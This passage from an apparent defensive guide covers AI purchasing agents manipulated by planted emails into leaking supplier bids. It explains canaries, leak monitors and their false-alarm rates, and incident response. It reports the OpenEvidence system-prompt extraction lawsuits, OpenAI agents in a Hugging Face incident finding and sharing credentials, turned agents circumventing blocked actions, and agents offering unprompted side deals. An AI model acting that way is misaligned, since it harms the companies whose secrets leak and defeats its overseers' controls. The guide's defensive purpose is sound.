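Nobody can read all of this by hand. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its log in hours, a job it says would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first refused the task because the log was full of real attack commands, so it ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The manufacturer should check in advance that the model it plans to use will process this kind of material.

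### Where to place canaries

Canaries can reveal a theft that looks normal in the logs. Each store should hold a different one, so that an alarm shows where the leak began.

- **Among the bids:** a false bid of $93.47 from an invented supplier, with an email address that the manufacturer monitors. The price is too high to win, and the ordering software rejects it in any case. The manufacturer must never quote it to real suppliers as a competing offer.
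- **In memory, old chats and the document index:** false access tokens that open nothing and alert security staff when someone tries to use them.
- **Beside the design file:** a false drawing with a part number that appears nowhere else. If a competitor or a parts maker asks about that number, someone has seen the drawing.

False tokens seem especially promising against attacking agents. On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed writing to the site, and shared them with other agents. A false token among them could have raised an alarm the day before the main break-in began. The Drift thieves also searched for passwords and might have tried a false token too. OpenAI is now adding decoys to its research systems.

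The number of canaries matters when a thief takes only part of a store. Suppose the agent's memory holds 200 notes, ten of them false. A thief who copies 20 notes at random has a 66% chance of taking at least one false note. Even if the thief takes one, the manufacturer learns of the theft only if the thief uses it or if opening it raises an alarm. These alarms work best on notes that no real task would require, because otherwise the agent will set them off during ordinary searches.

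The agent shouldn't have a list of the canaries, since a supplier could get the list by questioning the agent. Employees who handle the bids also need a way to check a suspicious record with security staff before acting on it.

Canaries are much weaker as a filter on outgoing text. El Yagoubi and colleagues planted unique markers among some of the sensitive facts and searched for exact copies. They report no false alarms, but the markers accounted for only 8% of the leaks they detected. Searches for standard formats, such as credit card numbers, found another 10%. Detecting the remaining 82% required a language model, often because the agent had reworded the information. Only some of the facts carried markers, so 8% isn't the chance that a marker will catch a leak. But an agent that paraphrases the bids, for example by writing "the lowest offer is in the high eighties", won't copy a marker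 stored beside them.

### The cost of false alarms

Language models catch more reworded leaks but raise more false alarms. The small model that El Yagoubi and colleagues used as a judge missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. A human expert reviewed 100 of the leaks their system had detected and agreed with 94.

Those error rates look low, but real leaks are rare. Suppose the purchasing agents write 1,000 messages a month and one contains a leak. The judge has a 93% chance of catching it, and will also flag about 48 harmless messages:

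999 × 0.048 ≈ 48

In a test where half the messages contain leaks, a monitor might be right about 95% of the time when it raises an alarm. In normal work, where leaks are much rarer, only about one in 50 of the same monitor's alarms might be real. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many false alarms its monitor raises in a normal month, as well as how accurate it is in a test.

The manufacturer can reduce the number of false alarms by checking fewer messages. If data labels show that 900 of the 1,000 messages came from agents that had read nothing secret, the judge needs to check only the other 100 and will raise about five false alarms. Combining signals also helps, as it did at Hugging Face. An odd phrase alone may mean nothing, but it is worth a phone call if the agent used it in an email to a supplier a minute after opening another supplier's bid.

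OpenAI tested a different kind of monitor on past runs from the Hugging Face incident. The monitor, a feature called "auto-review", has a second model check tool calls that need extra permissions before they are executed. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. That is encouraging for attacks as aggressive as this one, but the runs were chosen because they went wrong, so the test didn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. The monitor might also miss a quiet leak in an ordinary email, because sending the email might not need extra permissions.

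### Signs that an agent has been turned

Most signs of a turned agent also have innocent explanations, so each needs a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to open files outside its task | The task description was vague | What it read just before the attempt |
| It keeps trying new ways around a blocked action | A rule is too strict | Whether the action would help an outsider |
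| Its memory contains a preference that nobody at the company wrote | It summarized an employee's remark badly | Which email or web page came before the note |
| Its report differs from the messages it sent | It made an error in the summary | The mail server's copy |
| It favors one supplier more than before | That supplier has improved | Prices and delivery records from another system |
| A supplier's offers land just below the best competing bid | The supplier knows the market well | How often this happened on earlier orders |

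The last sign can appear even when the logs contain no trace of a leak, because the leak may have happened by phone or through another company. Suppose that, in the past, supplier A undercut the best competing bid by 1% or less on one order in five. It then does so on six of the next eight orders. If nothing has changed and the orders are independent, the chance of six or more such offers in eight orders is about 0.12%. The manufacturer has five suppliers, which raises the chance that at least one shows such a pattern by luck to about 0.6%. That is low enough to justify an investigation, though a new sales manager at supplier A could also explain the pattern.

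## Responding to a suspected theft

Suppose supplier A keeps bidding just below the best competing offer, and the manufacturer then finds that its purchasing agent sent A an odd email last week. The manufacturer doesn't know yet whether A stole anything, but it should still act, because the first steps are easy to reverse and the evidence may soon disappear.

### The first hours

Security staff should start by cutting the agent's outgoing connections, since a theft may still be going on. They should block these in the network and in the program that sends email, because a turned agent may ignore an instruction to stop. They also need to stop its sub-agents, scheduled tasks and any emails waiting to go out. A buyer can phone all five suppliers to say that replies will be late, which gives A no hint of an investigation.

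Next, staff should copy the agent's context and memory before anyone resets the agent, because any sentence a rival planted may exist nowhere else. Nobody should question the agent until the copy is complete, since every new message changes the context. The copy should include the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool calls, model version and the mail server's record of outgoing messages. Staff should also hash each file and record who handled it, to help show a court that nobody altered the evidence.

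Staff also have to suspend automatic deletion, including any 30-day limit on old chats. The company that hosts the model may have its own copy of the chats. According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a set of articles from the US law firm Beck Reed Riden, hosts typically keep data for about 30 days to monitor abuse, even for business accounts. The manufacturer should immediately ask the host to preserve that copy.

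The third step is to revoke tokens. Cutting connections stops the agent, but a thief may be using copied tokens from another computer. If the logs show this happening, staff should revoke the tokens before doing anything else. They should also revoke the sub-agents' tokens and any passwords that employees typed into chats. They should issue replacements only after finding out how the thief got the old ones.

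Staff can then restore the system prompt, memory, price ceiling and supplier list from a trusted copy. A planted note can sit in memory for weeks before it takes effect, so the latest backup may not be clean. They should use a version from before the first suspicious entry, or start with an empty memory if they can't find one. The same email would still fool the restored agent, so they should replay the attack in a sandbox with false bids before reconnecting it.

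### What the rival knows, and whether to rebid

Investigators should distinguish between what the agent could open, what it did open, and what left the company. If the logs are incomplete, the company should plan as though the rival has everything the agent could open.

The other four suppliers may have a contractual right to be told that their bids leaked. If the stolen records include personal data, EU law generally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.

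Whether the manufacturer should restart the bidding depends on what supplier A learned. If A knows only the $95 ceiling, and another supplier has made a binding bid of $88, the manufacturer can refuse any higher bid and continue the current round. If A has the design file, a new round won't help.

The decision is harder when A has seen the other bids. Suppose A would have bid $84 a part but bid $87.50 after learning that its best competitor had bid $88. On 10,000 parts, the leak costs the manufacturer $35,000. If a new round costs $10,000 in staff time and delay, and r is the chance that it brings A back to $84, rebidding pays on average when

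r × $35,000 > $10,000

or when r is above about 29%. Repeating the same round may not achieve that, because A still knows roughly what the others will bid. The manufacturer can improve its chances by inviting a new supplier, or by changing the quantity or delivery date so that the old bids are a poorer guide.

The manufacturer could also exclude A and pay $88. That costs $5,000 more than accepting A's offer, a small price for keeping the contract from a thief. But it would need good evidence against A first.

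### Why it is hard to prove who did it

An email from A's address doesn't prove that A wrote it. Someone may have broken into A's mail system, and a competing supplier would benefit if the manufacturer expelled A. Even if A's negotiating agent sent the message, it may have done so without instructions from anyone at A, since agents in experiments have offered side deals without being told to.

An investigation may also end at a company that can't explain what happened. Epic, which sells software for medical records, accused the health company SelfRx of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. Epic later dropped those claims, and SelfRx said it didn't know who took the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*).

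Identifying the person who took a secret doesn't necessarily implicate their new employer. When X.AI sued OpenAI, X.AI pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI", according to the ruling quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

A fast response to a suspected theft can weaken a later lawsuit. X.AI obtained a court order that kept an engineer from starting at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. Beck Reed Riden notes that X.AI then had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything he took. A company should still protect the secret first, because a lawsuit can't make leaked information secret again.

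Courts accept indirect evidence of use. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide won a preliminary order against a competitor founded by its former chief executive. An expert said the competitor couldn't have developed its driving technology independently in the ten weeks since a former WeRide employee's last day. The software company Autodesk got past an early challenge by alleging that a competitor's product had the same odd bugs as its own. A canary, such as the part number in the false drawing, can provide similar evidence.

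### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, runs an AI service that uses the medical literature to answer doctors' questions. In 2025 it sued three competitors, alleging that they had posed as medical professionals and questioned the service to learn its system prompt.

OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian company, on February 26, 2025. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) describes a service that gave the public two questions a week and health professionals unlimited use. To register, professionals entered their National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that the US government issues to healthcare providers. OpenEvidence alleged that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered in September 2024 using the number of a real professional in Florida.

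According to the complaint, Mullie tried dozens of times on November 9 to get the system prompt, sometimes disguising the attempts as medical questions. In December, OpenEvidence's lawyers wrote to Pathway, demanding that it stop and disclose what it had obtained. OpenEvidence said that Pathway offered only a "voluntary pause", refused to give details, and tried to use the service again.

OpenEvidence alleged "on information and belief" that Pathway had obtained at least part of the prompt and used it to improve its own product. It acknowledged that exactly how much Pathway had obtained was unclear.

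Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives a different account. Pathway said the case rested on a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept answering that the questions were outside its scope. OpenEvidence had quoted Mullie's questions but left out the replies. Pathway also said Mullie was a licensed Canadian doctor who had no US number and had registered under his own name. It called the chat ordinary benchmarking and said OpenEvidence's own technical lead had posed as a doctor to test Pathway's product.

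Legal commentators discussed a related defense, that the questioning was reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made), which US trade secret law allows. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bloomberg Law (*Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025) that extracting system prompts was a widely practiced form of reverse engineering. He also doubted that the prompt was a deep secret, calling such prompts "a really thin layer of instructions" over an existing model.

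Doximity, a much larger company that runs a network for doctors, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. In October OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit but kept the right to bring the claims again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity.

OpenEvidence filed the second suit in California in June 2025, against Veracity Health, the company behind Vera Health. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health*, a blog post by another competitor, OpenEvidence alleged more than 600 attempts to gain access by impersonating health professionals. The companies told the court on October 31 that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). They didn't make the terms public.

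The Doximity case lasted longest. OpenEvidence sued on June 20, 2025, alleging that Doximity's engineers had posed as doctors, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. Doximity denied the allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). Doximity also countersued for defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices.

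*醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), which draws on reporting by Fierce Healthcare, says that OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim in its lawsuit with Doximity but continued with claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns let both sides' claims proceed. The companies then began exchanging evidence, and OpenEvidence had a deadline to hand over important messages after a dispute about the history of its messaging app.

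OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026, before that deadline, and asked the court to permanently dismiss all claims and counterclaims. Hughes (2026) confirms the settlement in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

These cases never established whether any of the three competitors obtained the system prompt, whether such a prompt can be a trade secret, whether questioning a chatbot is an improper way to get one, or whether a false professional number makes access to a partly public service illegal. Judge Stearns' ruling didn't resolve these questions, because a claim can proceed before anyone has proved it.

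Doximity's defamation claim also shows the risk of publicly accusing a suspected thief too early. The manufacturer can tell its lawyers and the police that it suspects A without telling the other suppliers.

### Three possible claims

A US company can bring several claims over the same theft. The main ones require different evidence:

| Claim | What the victim must show | Main difficulty for OpenEvidence |
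|---|---|---|
| Theft of a trade secret | It took reasonable measures to protect valuable secret information, and someone acquired, disclosed or used it improperly | Showing that anyone got the prompt |
| Computer fraud | Someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond it, and obtained information | Part of the service was open to everyone |
| Breach of contract | The other side agreed to terms, broke them and caused harm | Showing agreement and harm |

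The federal trade secret statute lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage among improper means, but excludes reverse engineering. Using someone else's professional number looks like misrepresentation, while asking a public chatbot a plain question looks more like reverse engineering. Kenedy and Rutledge, two lawyers writing for Law Bulletin Media (2025), consider it unclear whether the questioning is more like taking a machine apart or breaking in to steal its blueprints.

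Pathway also argued that the statute doesn't cover a failed attempt. Courts can block a threatened theft, but a company seeking damages needs evidence that the rival got something. The manufacturer should therefore save its agent's replies as well as the supplier's messages. If the mail server has a copy of an email that gave A the other four bids, the manufacturer can prove that A got confidential information, whereas OpenEvidence could only suspect that Pathway had.

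The company also has to describe the secret precisely. The law firm Beck Reed Riden cites a Texas case in which the court rejected a description that amounted to "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". A specific description, such as "the four competing bids for this order", is much easier to defend.

A computer fraud claim depends on whether the access was authorized. Pathway relied on one ruling that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't cover public websites, and on another that breaking a site's terms isn't enough by itself to violate the Act. But a company can withdraw permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) cites a 2016 ruling that Facebook could revoke another company's access to its systems. A letter telling the suspected rival that it no longer has permission therefore makes any later access harder to excuse.

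Private suits under the act usually require a loss of at least $5,000. OpenEvidence said it spent well over that investigating and blocking accounts, while Pathway argued that such costs don't count unless the intruder harmed the system. The manufacturer should record the hours its staff spend investigating and restoring the agent, and keep them separate from the cost of new defenses.

When an intruder uses an AI agent, it can also be unclear who accessed the computer. In March 2026 Amazon won an order against Perplexity, whose AI assistant shopped on Amazon from users' accounts. An appeals court vacated the order on August 4, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court held that, on those facts, the user accessed the site, not the AI tool. A manufacturer that finds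 an unfamiliar agent in its supplier portal should therefore try to identify who sent it, not just who built it.

This law is harder to apply to a planted email, because the supplier never logs in. It writes to an address meant for suppliers' emails, and the manufacturer's own agent opens the files. A trade secret claim may work better, since the manufacturer can focus it on the deception.

On the contract claim, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence's terms weren't binding because nobody had to accept them before using the service. The manufacturer can avoid that dispute by having each supplier sign terms before the manufacturer's agent answers any questions. The terms should bar the supplier and its own agents from trying to obtain other suppliers' bids or the instructions given to the manufacturer's agent.

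### When public information can still be protected

Asking for public information can become improper if a machine does it on a large enough scale. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could get each quote, but according to Beck Reed Riden, the appeals court held that using a bot to take more than any person practicably could "may well be" improper.

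The ruling would help a company whose rival asks its agent hundreds of thousands of questions to copy its records or abilities, but it would do little against a rival that learns a price ceiling from seven questions anyone could type by hand.

Technology can also change what counts as improper. A court ruled in 1970 that photographing a competitor's unfinished factory from the air might be improper. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg Law that anyone can now look at Google Earth.

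The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted in 2016, defines a trade secret much as US law does and also allows people to study and test products that are available to the public. It prohibits unauthorized access to files containing the secret, and any other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". That broad wording could cover deceptive questioning of an agent even if a judge decided that chatting with it isn't unauthorized access.

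A ban on reverse engineering in the supplier's terms could strengthen a trade secret claim in Europe, while in the US it may support only a contract claim. Kenedy and Rutledge cite a US ruling that breaking terms of service doesn't make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Under the EU directive's preamble, a contract can rule out reverse engineering, though national law may limit such clauses.

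A victim shouldn't wait long to sue under either US or EU law. The US statute allows three years from when the victim discovered the theft or should have discovered it. EU countries set their own limits, up to six years.

### Records that show reasonable protection

To show that it protected its prompt, OpenEvidence cited encryption, terms forbidding prompt attacks, model training to resist such attacks, and bans on suspicious accounts. It also said that employees signed confidentiality agreements and that only a handful of them could see the prompt.

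The manufacturer can gather similar evidence from the measures it already uses:

- Lists of which people and agents could open the bids, and when that access ended
- Signed confidentiality agreements with employees, suppliers and vendors
- Logs of blocked requests, approvals and canceled tokens
- Reports of security tests, with the date of each repair
- Earlier versions of the system prompt and data labels, showing what the company treated as secret before the theft

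These records can also hurt the company. If a test report describes a serious weakness and the manufacturer doesn't fix it for six months, the report would help the supplier argue that the manufacturer's protection wasn't reasonable.

The contract with the company that hosts the model belongs in the file too. In January 2026 a California court dismissed a woman's trade secret claim against OpenAI because she had developed her alleged secrets in ChatGPT and so disclosed them to the company. The law firm Beck Reed Riden considers the facts unusual but recommends business accounts where the provider promises confidentiality and doesn't train models on customers' data.

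Nobody knows how much protection a court would require for a secret held by a chatbot. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law that banning reverse engineering and then releasing the AI to the public shouldn't be enough. Goldman expects courts to accept at some point that a developer did enough, even if a clever person can still get around its defenses. An operator will be in a stronger position if the agent that talks to outsiders never had the secret in its context.

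### Why not to hack back

The manufacturer may want to break into A's server to find or delete the stolen bids. In the US this is generally a crime, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access and has no exception for victims of theft. It exempts lawful investigations by police and intelligence agencies. Many other countries have similar laws.

Hacking back can also hit the wrong target, since attackers often work through computers they have broken into. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first that the agents in its systems came from OpenAI's tests. Breaking into A's systems could also spoil the evidence against A and give A a legal claim against the manufacturer. Deleting one copy of a stolen price would not remove other copies or stop people who had seen it from remembering it. Planting instructions for A's agent to reveal the information it holds could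 expose the manufacturer to some of the same claims it wants to bring against A.

The manufacturer can investigate its own systems freely and leave canaries there. Its lawyers can send A a letter demanding that it preserve its records, but they should secure the manufacturer's own evidence first because the letter will alert A. If they expect A to destroy the records anyway, they can ask a court for an emergency order. In extraordinary cases, the US trade secret statute lets a judge order the seizure of property without warning its owner.
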